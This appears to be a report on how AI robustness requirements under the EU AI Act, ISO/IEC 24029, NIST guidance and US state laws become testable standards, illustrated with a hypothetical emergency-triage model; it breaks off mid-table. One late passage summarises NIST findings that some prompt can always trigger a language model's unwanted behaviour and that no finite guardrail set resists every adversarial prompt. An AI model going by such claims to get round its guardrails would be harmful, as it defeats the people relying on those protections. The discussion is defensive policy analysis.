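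Its general instructions require standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. But the European Commission also accepts specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". A standard could therefore consist of process requirements. An assessor could then verify objectively that the triage company had run a test, even if the standard set no criterion for how good the result must be.

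The specific instructions on robustness consist of two sentences in Annex II. The first calls for specifications on robustness, and the second requires them to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15's fourth paragraph. The Commission gave the standard writers no definition, metric or list of conditions, and did not mention distribution shift.

The Commission devotes four paragraphs to accuracy. It defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. Providers must select, declare and reliably measure their metrics, and the standards should set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system where that is justified. The short instructions on robustness are not unusual, since those on risk management, logging and human oversight are nearly as short. But they leave all the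 open questions in Article 15 to the standard writers.

Under the request, a standard that covers a legal requirement only in part must have an annex identifying what it leaves out, which could make the gaps visible. The annex to a robustness standard could state that the standard doesn't establish how a system will perform at an untested site, and the presumption of conformity would then not cover performance there. How useful this is depends on whether the committee regards performance at new sites as part of Article 15.

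The European Commission also checks the drafts, and it described its procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, JTC 21, as observers without a vote. In its final review, the Commission uses a checklist to confirm that tests are reproducible and that requirements concern the product and its properties, not the company's competence or resources. This favours rules about how the triage model performs over rules about how its maker works. But a reproducible test needs data fixed in advance, so it cannot include data from the next hospital to use the model.

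About a dozen officials applied the same checklist to all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because it is based on a different understanding of risk. CEN and CENELEC may build on other international standards, including ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, if these are compatible with the Act.

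The Commission can judge whether a draft standard matches the law, but it describes the technical content as a matter for the standards organisations. If they fail, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### What the standard writers finished first

On 14–16 October 2025, six weeks after the deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not name. If a draft received a positive response in the public enquiry, the organisations would publish it without the usual formal vote and deal with any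 comments from the enquiry in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

This shortcut matters when a standard covers an unsolved problem. An expert might object during the enquiry that a robustness test is weak evidence of how a system will perform in new hospitals. The committee could publish the test anyway and take up the objection later. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers who followed it would have the presumption of conformity while the objection was unresolved.

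EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to reach the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

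Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and records through which a company controls its work. The October 2025 draft, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is about 55 pages long. About one page covers verification and validation, the checks that a product meets its specification and suits its purpose, and about two cover monitoring after the sale. The draft equates quality with meeting every duty the Act places on providers. Those duties include an appropriate level of robustness, so the triage company would have to look elsewhere to learn what that level is. An annex covers how the draft relates to the other harmonised standards, most of which did not yet exist.

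Those other standards include the EN 18229 series, which the committee calls the AI trustworthiness framework. Records conflict on what Part 2 covers. An early record of the *AI trustworthiness framework* project from DIN, the German standards institute, titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" and gives a start date of May 2025. The Serbian institute, ISS, also describes it as covering accuracy and robustness, and lists a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. But *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists Part 2 as "Transparency". A later DIN record keeps the old title, but its summary describes transparency requirements.

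Accuracy and robustness then reappeared as separate projects. DIN's entries for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, both give 4 August 2026 as the start date.

| Standard | Subject | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging | Under development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
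| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project since August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since August 2026 |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development in July 2026 |

These records give no reason why the committee moved accuracy and robustness out of Part 2 or separated them. Each part of the series now covers one subject. The Commission had criticised the structure and scope of the drafts in February 2025, but nothing in the records links that criticism to the change. By the August start date, the committee had already been working on the two subjects together for more than a year, so it didn't necessarily start from scratch.

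### The dispute over the drafting process

The reasons for the change may be in the committee's minutes, but these are not public. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and better balance the interests represented in the process, which it said large companies dominated. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

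The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. In the 2016 James Elliott Construction case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that the public interest required disclosing finished standards. The European Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before a standard appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that it did not have a list of the experts' employers. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others are or whom they work for.

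The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders can't check this figure against a public list. A head count would also miss differences in influence, because large companies can more easily pay people to attend years of meetings. The Commission also argued, more convincingly, that turning a legal duty into a technical specification takes people who build such systems, many of whom work in industry.

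In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Commission had clarified much about its oversight but that important questions about transparency remained. The case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026) lists a decision on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced that she had nonetheless asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

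More openness would especially help with the robustness standard. The finished standard shows which test the committee chose. The minutes could show whether the experts thought the test was adequate, settled for it because nothing better existed, or left out a threshold because they disagreed about it. A hospital that relies on the standard has good reason to know which of these happened.

### Why the duties moved to 2027 and 2028

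The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 along with the other high-risk requirements. The requirements for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were that standards and alternative guidance were late and that the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time.

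Because of the delay, if the triage company lawfully sells its model to one hospital before the duties start, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The recital on this grace period doesn't settle whether tuning the model on a new hospital's data would count as a significant change. If it did, a supplier could lose its exemption by doing what probably works best against distribution shift. The Act has a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter for public hospitals.

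Article 15 may also apply less fully to a model that is a medical device. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit individual requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, as long as the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

The delay can be read as an admission that the methods are missing. The Commission called the subjects "technically complex and novel" when it set a new deadline in 2025. In its review, it criticised the level of detail in the drafts, as one would expect if the experts didn't know what to specify. The first standard to be finished governs how companies organise their work, while the one on robustness is among the last. The Commission has also yet to bring about the benchmarks expected under Article 15.

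The standards may instead be late for ordinary reasons. The Commission made its first request before the law was final and had to replace it. Its second deadline was unrealistic from the start. Writing standards by consensus is slow. Quality management was an easy place to begin because the committee could draw on established standards such as ISO 9001. Member states were also late in setting up their national authorities, which requires no advance in machine learning.

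Logging is the best test of whether the delay comes from scientific difficulty or ordinary lateness. Recording what a system did is mostly conventional engineering, yet the logging standard was also unfinished in July 2026, so scientific difficulty can't explain the whole delay. It doesn't neatly explain the order of work either, since human oversight also raises hard research questions and still became a separate part before accuracy and robustness did. Most of the delay looks like ordinary lateness. Robustness may have fallen further behind because it is harder, but the public records aren't detailed enough to show this.

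The texts themselves are stronger evidence that legislators turned an open problem into a duty. Article 15 leaves open both the level of robustness and how to measure it, and the Commission refers these questions to a committee in two sentences of its request. More time won't necessarily change this. The new dates don't depend on whether a robustness standard exists, and the request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it. If Part 5 lets providers choose their own tests and limits, the committee could finish it by then without any progress on the research problem.

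## How ISO/IEC standards test robustness

The committee drafting the European robustness standard can build on ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations made up of national bodies. Neural networks are models made of layers of simple connected units, and they include most current image and language models. Part 1, published in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, surveys the methods. Part 2 covers mathematical proof, and Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical testing.

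### Part 1: a definition and three kinds of evidence

Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, the report mainly concerns changes in the input data, but the definition also covers hardware failure. Taken literally, the definition would require the triage model to rank patients correctly from a note in a language it has never seen, or after its server has failed.

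In the same report, ISO/IEC argues that being robust to inputs unlike its training data is too vague a goal for a network, because the network could meet it fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. The definition's "any circumstances" is even vaguer, so the definition would also make a poor goal. A tester therefore has to start by setting narrower goals and choosing metrics for them, then plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goals.

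If it has not, the tester goes back to an earlier step. The open-ended list of examples of what to do there includes adding goals, changing metrics and replanning tests, but not retraining the model. A company could use this loop to repair a badly designed test or, less honestly, to change the metric until the triage model passed.

ISO/IEC sorts methods for testing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods measure how performance changes when the data change. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement. They include field trials, in which people try a system in the actual situations it is meant for. A field trial at the fourth hospital would come closest to answering its doctors' question, but the result would apply only to that hospital in that month.

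In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls the robustness of neural networks an open area of research and describes the methods as giving "several partial indicators" instead of assessing robustness as a whole. Testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything, and they have no general method for judging whether a dataset is relevant. This is evidence that unsolved problems can enter standards without being presented as solved.

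CEN-CENELEC adopted the document in December 2023 as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives the triage company no presumption of conformity. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) correctly lists it as non-harmonised and optional. Tamponi and colleagues mistakenly refer to it as an existing harmonised standard.

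### Part 2: proving that small changes do not matter

Formal verification, as ISO/IEC (2023) sets it out in Part 2, takes three steps. Engineers first write the network down as an exact mathematical function f. They then state the property they want to prove. For an input x and a tolerance ε, a common choice is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each component

Finally, they run a program that looks for a proof. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

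ISO/IEC gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "car" and asks whether changing a pixel could change the label. Testing every altered image is impossible in practice. Even for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, if each pixel can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

An invented image of just two pixels is enough to show how a proof gets around this. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, let x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. Suppose the network computes

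h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
s = h₁ − h₂

and answers "car" whenever s is positive. For this image h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0.1 and s is 0.4, so the answer is "car".

If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.05, then x₁ lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35. So h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.2, which means s is at least 0.2. We therefore know, without testing any of the images, that every image in the range gets the label "car".

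With ε = 0.15, the same calculation shows only that s is at least −0.2, which is inconclusive. The calculation combines the smallest possible h₁ with the largest possible h₂, although no single image produces both. Treating the cases h₂ = 0 and h₂ > 0 separately is more exact and shows that s never falls below 0.1, so the label is safe. With ε = 0.25, the label is not safe. The image with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.55 is a counterexample because it gives s = −0.1.

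Carrying ranges through the network in this way is a simple form of abstract interpretation, one of the techniques in Part 2. Solvers, another Part 2 technique, can get exact results by splitting the problem into cases, but each unit that may be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so fifty such units can produce about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out many of these without checking each one, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete for networks built from such units, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

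ISO/IEC says formal methods apply to all types of neural network but acknowledges that they can be hard to scale. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC (2025) says statistical methods can explore the possible inputs more widely than formal methods and find failures, but cannot prove that none remain.

### Randomised smoothing

Researchers have a way to get guarantees for larger networks, though neither Part 2's contents list nor the draft of Part 3 names it. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives the leading label to a share pA of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer then stays the same for every input within a distance

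R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst-case network that could have produced those shares. If the input moves a distance r, the leading label's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Both bounds equal 50% at r = 0.64, so that is the shortest distance at which the runner-up could tie the leading label.

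This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. On the 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 0.64 allows one pixel to change by 0.64 if no other pixel changes. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value can change by less than half a step on the usual 256-shade scale.

The method scales well because it only needs to run the network, regardless of the network's internal structure. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed version of the model, which is slower and usually less accurate on clean inputs. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates pA and pB from a sample.

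### Why the proofs stop short of the fourth hospital

Suppose the triage company takes a 45-year-old patient with a pulse of 90 and proves that its model gives the same priority to anyone with the same note who is aged 44 to 46 and has a pulse of 88 to 92. The proof does not cover an 85-year-old whose heart attack begins with confusion. If the company repeated the proof for all 3,000 of its test patients, it would still cover only patients very similar to those the first three hospitals had treated. ISO/IEC states that such guarantees do not extend even to the other samples in the same dataset.

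Making ε larger does not solve the problem. A range wide enough to include both patients would also include people who need different priorities, and a model that gave them all the same priority would be dangerous. According to the draft of Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2022), a stability criterion requires knowing the expected output beforehand and suits regions where the right answer is known to be similar. This works for a photograph of a car, which still shows a car after noise is added, but the company doesn't know the right answers for patients at an unfamiliar hospital.

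The nurses' "CP" is an even harder case, because two identical records from different hospitals can need different priorities. The distance between the records is zero, so every stability proof for the first also covers the second. The model gives the second record the same priority as the first, and the proof is valid even when that priority is wrong.

Besides these local properties, ISO/IEC describes global ones, which hold for all possible inputs, and mentions systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Engineers can state global properties when each input has a clear meaning, as a patient's age and oxygen level do. The company might prove that its model never gives low priority to anyone with an oxygen level below 85%, whatever the rest of the record contains. This proof would hold at the fourth hospital and any other that records oxygen in the same way, so formal methods can help more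 with distribution shift than the pixel examples suggest. But the proof prevents only the mistakes that someone has thought of and can write as a rule, and it is difficult to write such rules for the free text of a nurse's note.

Part 2 also makes an assumption that fails under distribution shift. ISO/IEC recommends that training data be representative of the data expected in use, but the triage company can't ensure this for hospitals it has never seen. If it could, it would have much less need for a robustness standard.

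### Part 3: measuring the drop

The third part deals most directly with distribution shift. ISO/IEC lists it as under development, at the stage after voting on the draft has closed. The Serbian standards institute's ISO/IEC entry dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

The draft keeps the "any circumstances" definition but distinguishes two kinds of robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended use, and out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, ISO/IEC counts a poor microphone as an in-domain problem and Austrian German as an out-of-domain one. A change in the proportions of familiar data also counts as out-of-domain, as when a system designed for equal numbers of men and women serves a population that is 80% men. The fourth hospital could fall into either category, because some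 of its patients are new to the model and others are familiar types who arrive more often.

The company has to document the intended domain and which of the two kinds of robustness it is assessing. ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. No "shall" in the draft requires the company to test outside the domain, so it could assess the triage model only on noisy records from the first three hospitals and still comply with the standard.

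However, if the company declares that the model is for any European emergency department, the fourth hospital falls inside the domain. The draft then requires test data that are representative of the domain and cover it as far as possible. A narrower domain is easier to test but limits what the company can promise buyers.

The draft describes five ways to assess robustness:

| Method | What the tester measures | Who sets the pass mark |
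|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between normal and changed data | The organisation |
| Response to a known change | Share of altered inputs on which the system fails | The organisation |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Nobody: for comparing models |
| Reliability engineering | Probability that the system violates a stated property | The organisation |
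| Curvature | How simple the shape formed by the outputs is | Nobody: for comparing models |

The draft recommends the performance drop method especially for out-of-domain testing. Suppose the triage model misses 10% of urgent patients at the first three hospitals and 18% at a hospital whose records the company held back, a drop of eight percentage points. The model "shall be considered robust" in this respect if the company has set its threshold at ten points, but an identical model fails if a competitor has set its threshold at five. A model that misses 30% of urgent patients everywhere shows no drop and passes both thresholds, because the draft treats good performance and steady performance as separate matters.

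ISO/IEC requires a company to set its threshold before the assessment, base it on the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice, and justify the choice in writing. These rules make it harder to move the pass mark after a bad result, which is an improvement on the loop in Part 1. But the company still chooses the number, and may first look at how the model performs under normal conditions. The draft gives no figure for emergency triage and no example of the good practice a company would use to derive one.

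Another method in the table would help with the nurses' shorthand. Testers make a known change to an input and check whether the output responds as it should. The draft's examples include swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and adding web addresses to social media posts. The triage company could replace "shortness of breath" with "SOB" in a thousand notes and count how often the priority changes. It could do this without knowing which patients were truly urgent, but it would need to know the abbreviation. The draft limits this method to changes that testers understand well enough to model.

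Some of the draft's other suggestions provide poor evidence of how a model will perform at a new hospital. One is to treat low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. In the "CP" example, the model is just as confident at the fourth hospital, where it is wrong, because it receives the same record. Another suggestion is stratified cross-validation, in which testers repeatedly train on most of the data and test on the rest while keeping the share of each class constant. Because the share of urgent patients never changes, this method cannot test for label shift. Leaving out one whole hospital at a time would be more informative, though with three hospitals it yields only three results.

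When a tester uses one dataset for normal conditions and another for abnormal ones, ISO/IEC requires the main difference between them to be the one under test. This is hard to meet when comparing whole hospitals, because a new hospital differs in patients, software and shorthand at once. The company can treat "a different hospital" as the thing it is testing, but then it can't tell which difference caused a drop in performance or whether another hospital would see the same drop.

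The most useful rule for the doctors applies after the sale. The draft requires the organisation to regularly collect data representative of actual use and check them against the thresholds from the original validation, at a frequency the company sets according to risk. At the fourth hospital, these checks would eventually reveal the missed patients if someone established which of them had been urgent, but only after the model was already ranking the queue.

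### ISO/IEC 42001 and the managed process

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard that applies to organisations, not models. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its risks, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also set objectives, monitor its progress, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Outside bodies certify companies against the standard.

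None of this sets a required level of performance, and the standard contains no robustness test that the model could fail. One triage supplier might aim to miss at most 2% of urgent patients and another at most 20%. Both can satisfy the standard if they set their objectives through the required process, check the results and act on them. The process is still useful because a company that reviews complaints and monitoring data is more likely to notice that the fourth hospital is getting bad rankings.

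### The Joint Research Centre's objections

In 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* why such documents were not enough for the Act. The brief says that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A mistake that does the triage company little harm may seriously harm a patient. The brief also finds that international standards often focus on organisations, while the Act focuses on products, and that existing standards do not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

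Part 1 also contains only guidance, so it cannot support a presumption of conformity. Long lists of abstract requirements would be no better, so the JRC asks for clear criteria that providers can follow and assessors can check.

These objections apply best to ISO/IEC 42001, though the first applies only partly, because the standard requires organizations to consider effects on individuals and society. The JRC itself finds some of the standard's clauses worth reusing. The draft of Part 3 came a year later, deals with the network directly and sets requirements. Its weakness is that it lacks criteria, so two companies can both follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

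The JRC does not expect a European standard to remove that weakness entirely. It accepts that no standard may be able to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, so it asks for rules on how providers should choose their measures and under what conditions they should test. Under such a standard, the triage company would still propose its own threshold but would have to defend it against stated criteria.

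Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document can be as general and as precise as the JRC wants. They compare two medical image classifiers built on the same broad type of network. Researchers trained one to detect tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, because a change of population was the main concern. Other researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against deliberate attacks. A general standard can describe both tests but cannot specify which one matters for a provider's product. Tamponi and colleagues would use general standards for shared terms and principles, and add more detailed standards for each field.

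Defenders of the existing series argue that engineers need a common vocabulary and procedure before they can agree on anything stricter. Mavroyiannos and colleagues, some of whom work for the Cypriot standards organisation, make a version of this case. They reviewed 886 standards for an EU-funded project on AI in drones, vehicles and mobile networks, and chose to study Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 more closely. They value Part 1 because it lets project partners interpret robustness requirements in the same way. However, Part 1 provides terms and methods without any level to compare results with, and Part 2 offers ways of proving whatever property the user specifies. Mavroyiannos and colleagues therefore go too far in hoping that the two parts will let the project validate its robustness claims against a recognised "reference baseline".

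The argument for vocabulary still holds. Doctors at the fourth hospital could use the terms in Part 3 to ask whether the supplier tested outside the intended domain, which hospitals it tested on, and why it considered an eight-point drop acceptable. The draft requires the supplier to write down the answers but not to show them to customers. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the customer learns the tested level of robustness, but the supplier doesn't have to disclose its reasoning for the threshold.

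## How voluntary guidance becomes binding: NIST, state laws and purchasing

The AI guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. Its main text, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), covers every sector and sets no level of performance. It can still change a company's legal position, because a state can give legal protection to companies that follow it and a customer can make following it a condition of purchase.

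### What NIST concedes about measurement

NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", which is more modest than the "any circumstances" of ISO/IEC 24029. But NIST treats robustness and generalisability as synonyms, and it extends the goal to uses that nobody initially anticipated. That goal clearly covers the fourth hospital's older patients and unfamiliar shorthand, which fit the wording of Article 15 of the AI Act poorly.

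NIST lists a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles to managing AI risk. It warns that organisations may oversimplify or game metrics, and that laboratory results may differ from results in real use. It adds that failing to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is high or low, so the triage company can't treat its lack of data on the fourth hospital as evidence that the risk there is low.

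The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so where no guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people can't agree on what risk is tolerable. A system that assists or replaces people also needs a human baseline for comparison, which NIST considers hard to establish because AI performs tasks differently from humans. For example, the triage model and an experienced nurse might make the same number of mistakes but on different patients.

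The second part of the framework lists numbered items under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.5, they should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on how well this holds outside the conditions in which it was developed. A triage company that took both items seriously would document two facts more useful to doctors than most accuracy figures: that it developed the model on records from three hospitals, and that it couldn't estimate the miss rate at a fourth without labelled cases from there.

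MEASURE 2.6 is much more demanding. The organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly "if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". In voluntary guidance, this outcome works as an aim. A contract that required the supplier to meet every item would turn the aim into a promise, even though NIST's own account of measurement gives reasons to doubt that anyone could verify that the supplier had kept it. The supplier would have some protection because it sets its own risk tolerance.

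NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each item. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, reproduces actions such as logging the input whenever someone tries to use a system outside its valid range, and stress-testing for concept drift (concept shift over time). An unofficial copy of the Playbook at myctrl.tools includes the question "How much distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable?" The fourth hospital needs an answer to that question, but NIST leaves each organisation to answer it.

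The 2023 text was still current in August 2026, when NIST said a revision was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction gives NIST no reason to change what it wrote about measurement or generalisation.

### Why defences against attack stay provisional

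NIST is even more cautious about deliberate attacks. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) states that many tasks have no theoretically secure algorithm, which makes designing defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Researchers also lack reliable benchmarks, so they often can't compare defences. New defences may look strong until someone tries an attack their inventors had not foreseen.

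In the report, Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Fang and colleagues that detecting unfamiliar data can be impossible when it overlaps with familiar data. This matters for accidental shift too. In the "CP" example, the overlap is complete and nothing in the record marks it as unfamiliar, so the model can't meet the recommendation in MEASURE 2.6 to fail safely.

The report cites a finding that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. In June 2026 NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, so that breaking a system takes more resources than most attackers have. If he is right, a supplier's answer about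 security holds only for the date it was written, and a buyer who asks only before signing won't learn about attacks discovered later.

NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, focused on attacks on agents, on 9 November and invited comments until 18 December. According to a footnote in the 2025 edition, the document establishes no legal standard, requirement or defence. But a legislature can still give NIST's guidance that legal effect, and two states have tried.

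### A defence in Texas and a repealed duty in Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under one of its defences, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the main NIST framework, or with another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework. The triage model ranks patients rather than generating content, so its maker would probably rely on the main NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 instead of the Profile.

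The chapter also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise, whether or not the defendant follows NIST guidance.

The defence has little to do with robustness because the chapter mostly prohibits intentional acts, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require systems to be accurate or robust. If the triage model missed urgent patients at a Texas hospital because of distribution shift, the company would not need the defence, because it would not have broken any of the chapter's rules. The hospital would still have to tell patients that it was using AI, and in an emergency it would have to do so as soon as reasonably possible.

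The attorney general's powers may matter more. After a consumer complains of a violation, the attorney general can ask a company for the metrics it uses and for "any known limitations" of its system. A company that followed MEASURE 2.5 would already have a list of limitations. The list might help the company show that it complied with a recognised framework, but it could also prove that the company knew about a weakness. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such lists short.

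Substantial compliance also has no clear meaning for guidance that sets no pass mark, so a lax company could claim it as easily as a strict one. Because the defence refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in Texas. The EU's presumption of conformity is harder to obtain because the Commission first checks each standard.

Colorado tied its law more closely to the framework, then repealed and replaced that law. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care. They could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. LawFuel, a legal news site, lists ISO 42001 as an alternative basis for the programme. The duty concerned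 discrimination, so the fourth hospital might have needed this protection if the model served its older patients worse because of their age. The programme would have counted as evidence of care whatever the model's miss rate.

The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when automated tools "materially influence" decisions on matters such as employment, housing or healthcare. These duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that the attorney general has until the same date to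 issue rules defining "materially influence". Those rules may determine whether the law covers a tool that suggests an order of patients when nurses can change it.

Colorado had postponed the 2024 act until the end of June 2026 and repealed it before it took effect, so no court decided whether a programme modelled on NIST's framework amounts to reasonable care.

### Federal purchasing rules

A customer can require more than these laws do. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued one memorandum on how federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another on how they buy it (M-25-22). A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to follow both. Under M-25-21, AI that assesses patients' risks is presumed to be "high-impact". Agencies must test such systems before use, with tests that reflect the results they expect in practice, and then monitor for changes in the setting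 or the data. If a supplier won't share its model, the agency can test it by submitting cases and checking the output.

This comes close to what the fourth hospital's doctors want, because the buyer does the testing and can use its own patients. But the memorandum sets no acceptable miss rate, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in particular cases. Under the purchasing memorandum, contracts should also provide for monitoring a system's performance.

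A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include commitments to truthfulness and ideological neutrality. At a minimum, agencies must obtain from the supplier a usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad output. Researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is neutral, and a supplier can meet these minimum requirements without anyone measuring neutrality.

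### From a NIST item to a question on a form

Cities and counties rarely have the staff to test the AI systems they buy, so many send suppliers a questionnaire. A widely used one comes from the GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments formed in 2023. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the form works in practice, reports that more than 600 public bodies have joined the coalition. The form is voluntary in principle, but suppliers effectively have to complete it before they can join the coalition or sell to its members.

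The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* mentions the NIST AI RMF once, as an example under "Data Protection", where suppliers list frameworks they "comply with". The framework covers far more than data protection, and NIST sets no test of compliance with it. A competitor that has adopted a two-page policy might therefore give the same answer, "NIST AI RMF", that the triage company could truthfully give after years of careful measurement.

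Other questions on the form cover the same ground as particular NIST items, though the coalition doesn't present them as translations.

| NIST item | Closest question on the form | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
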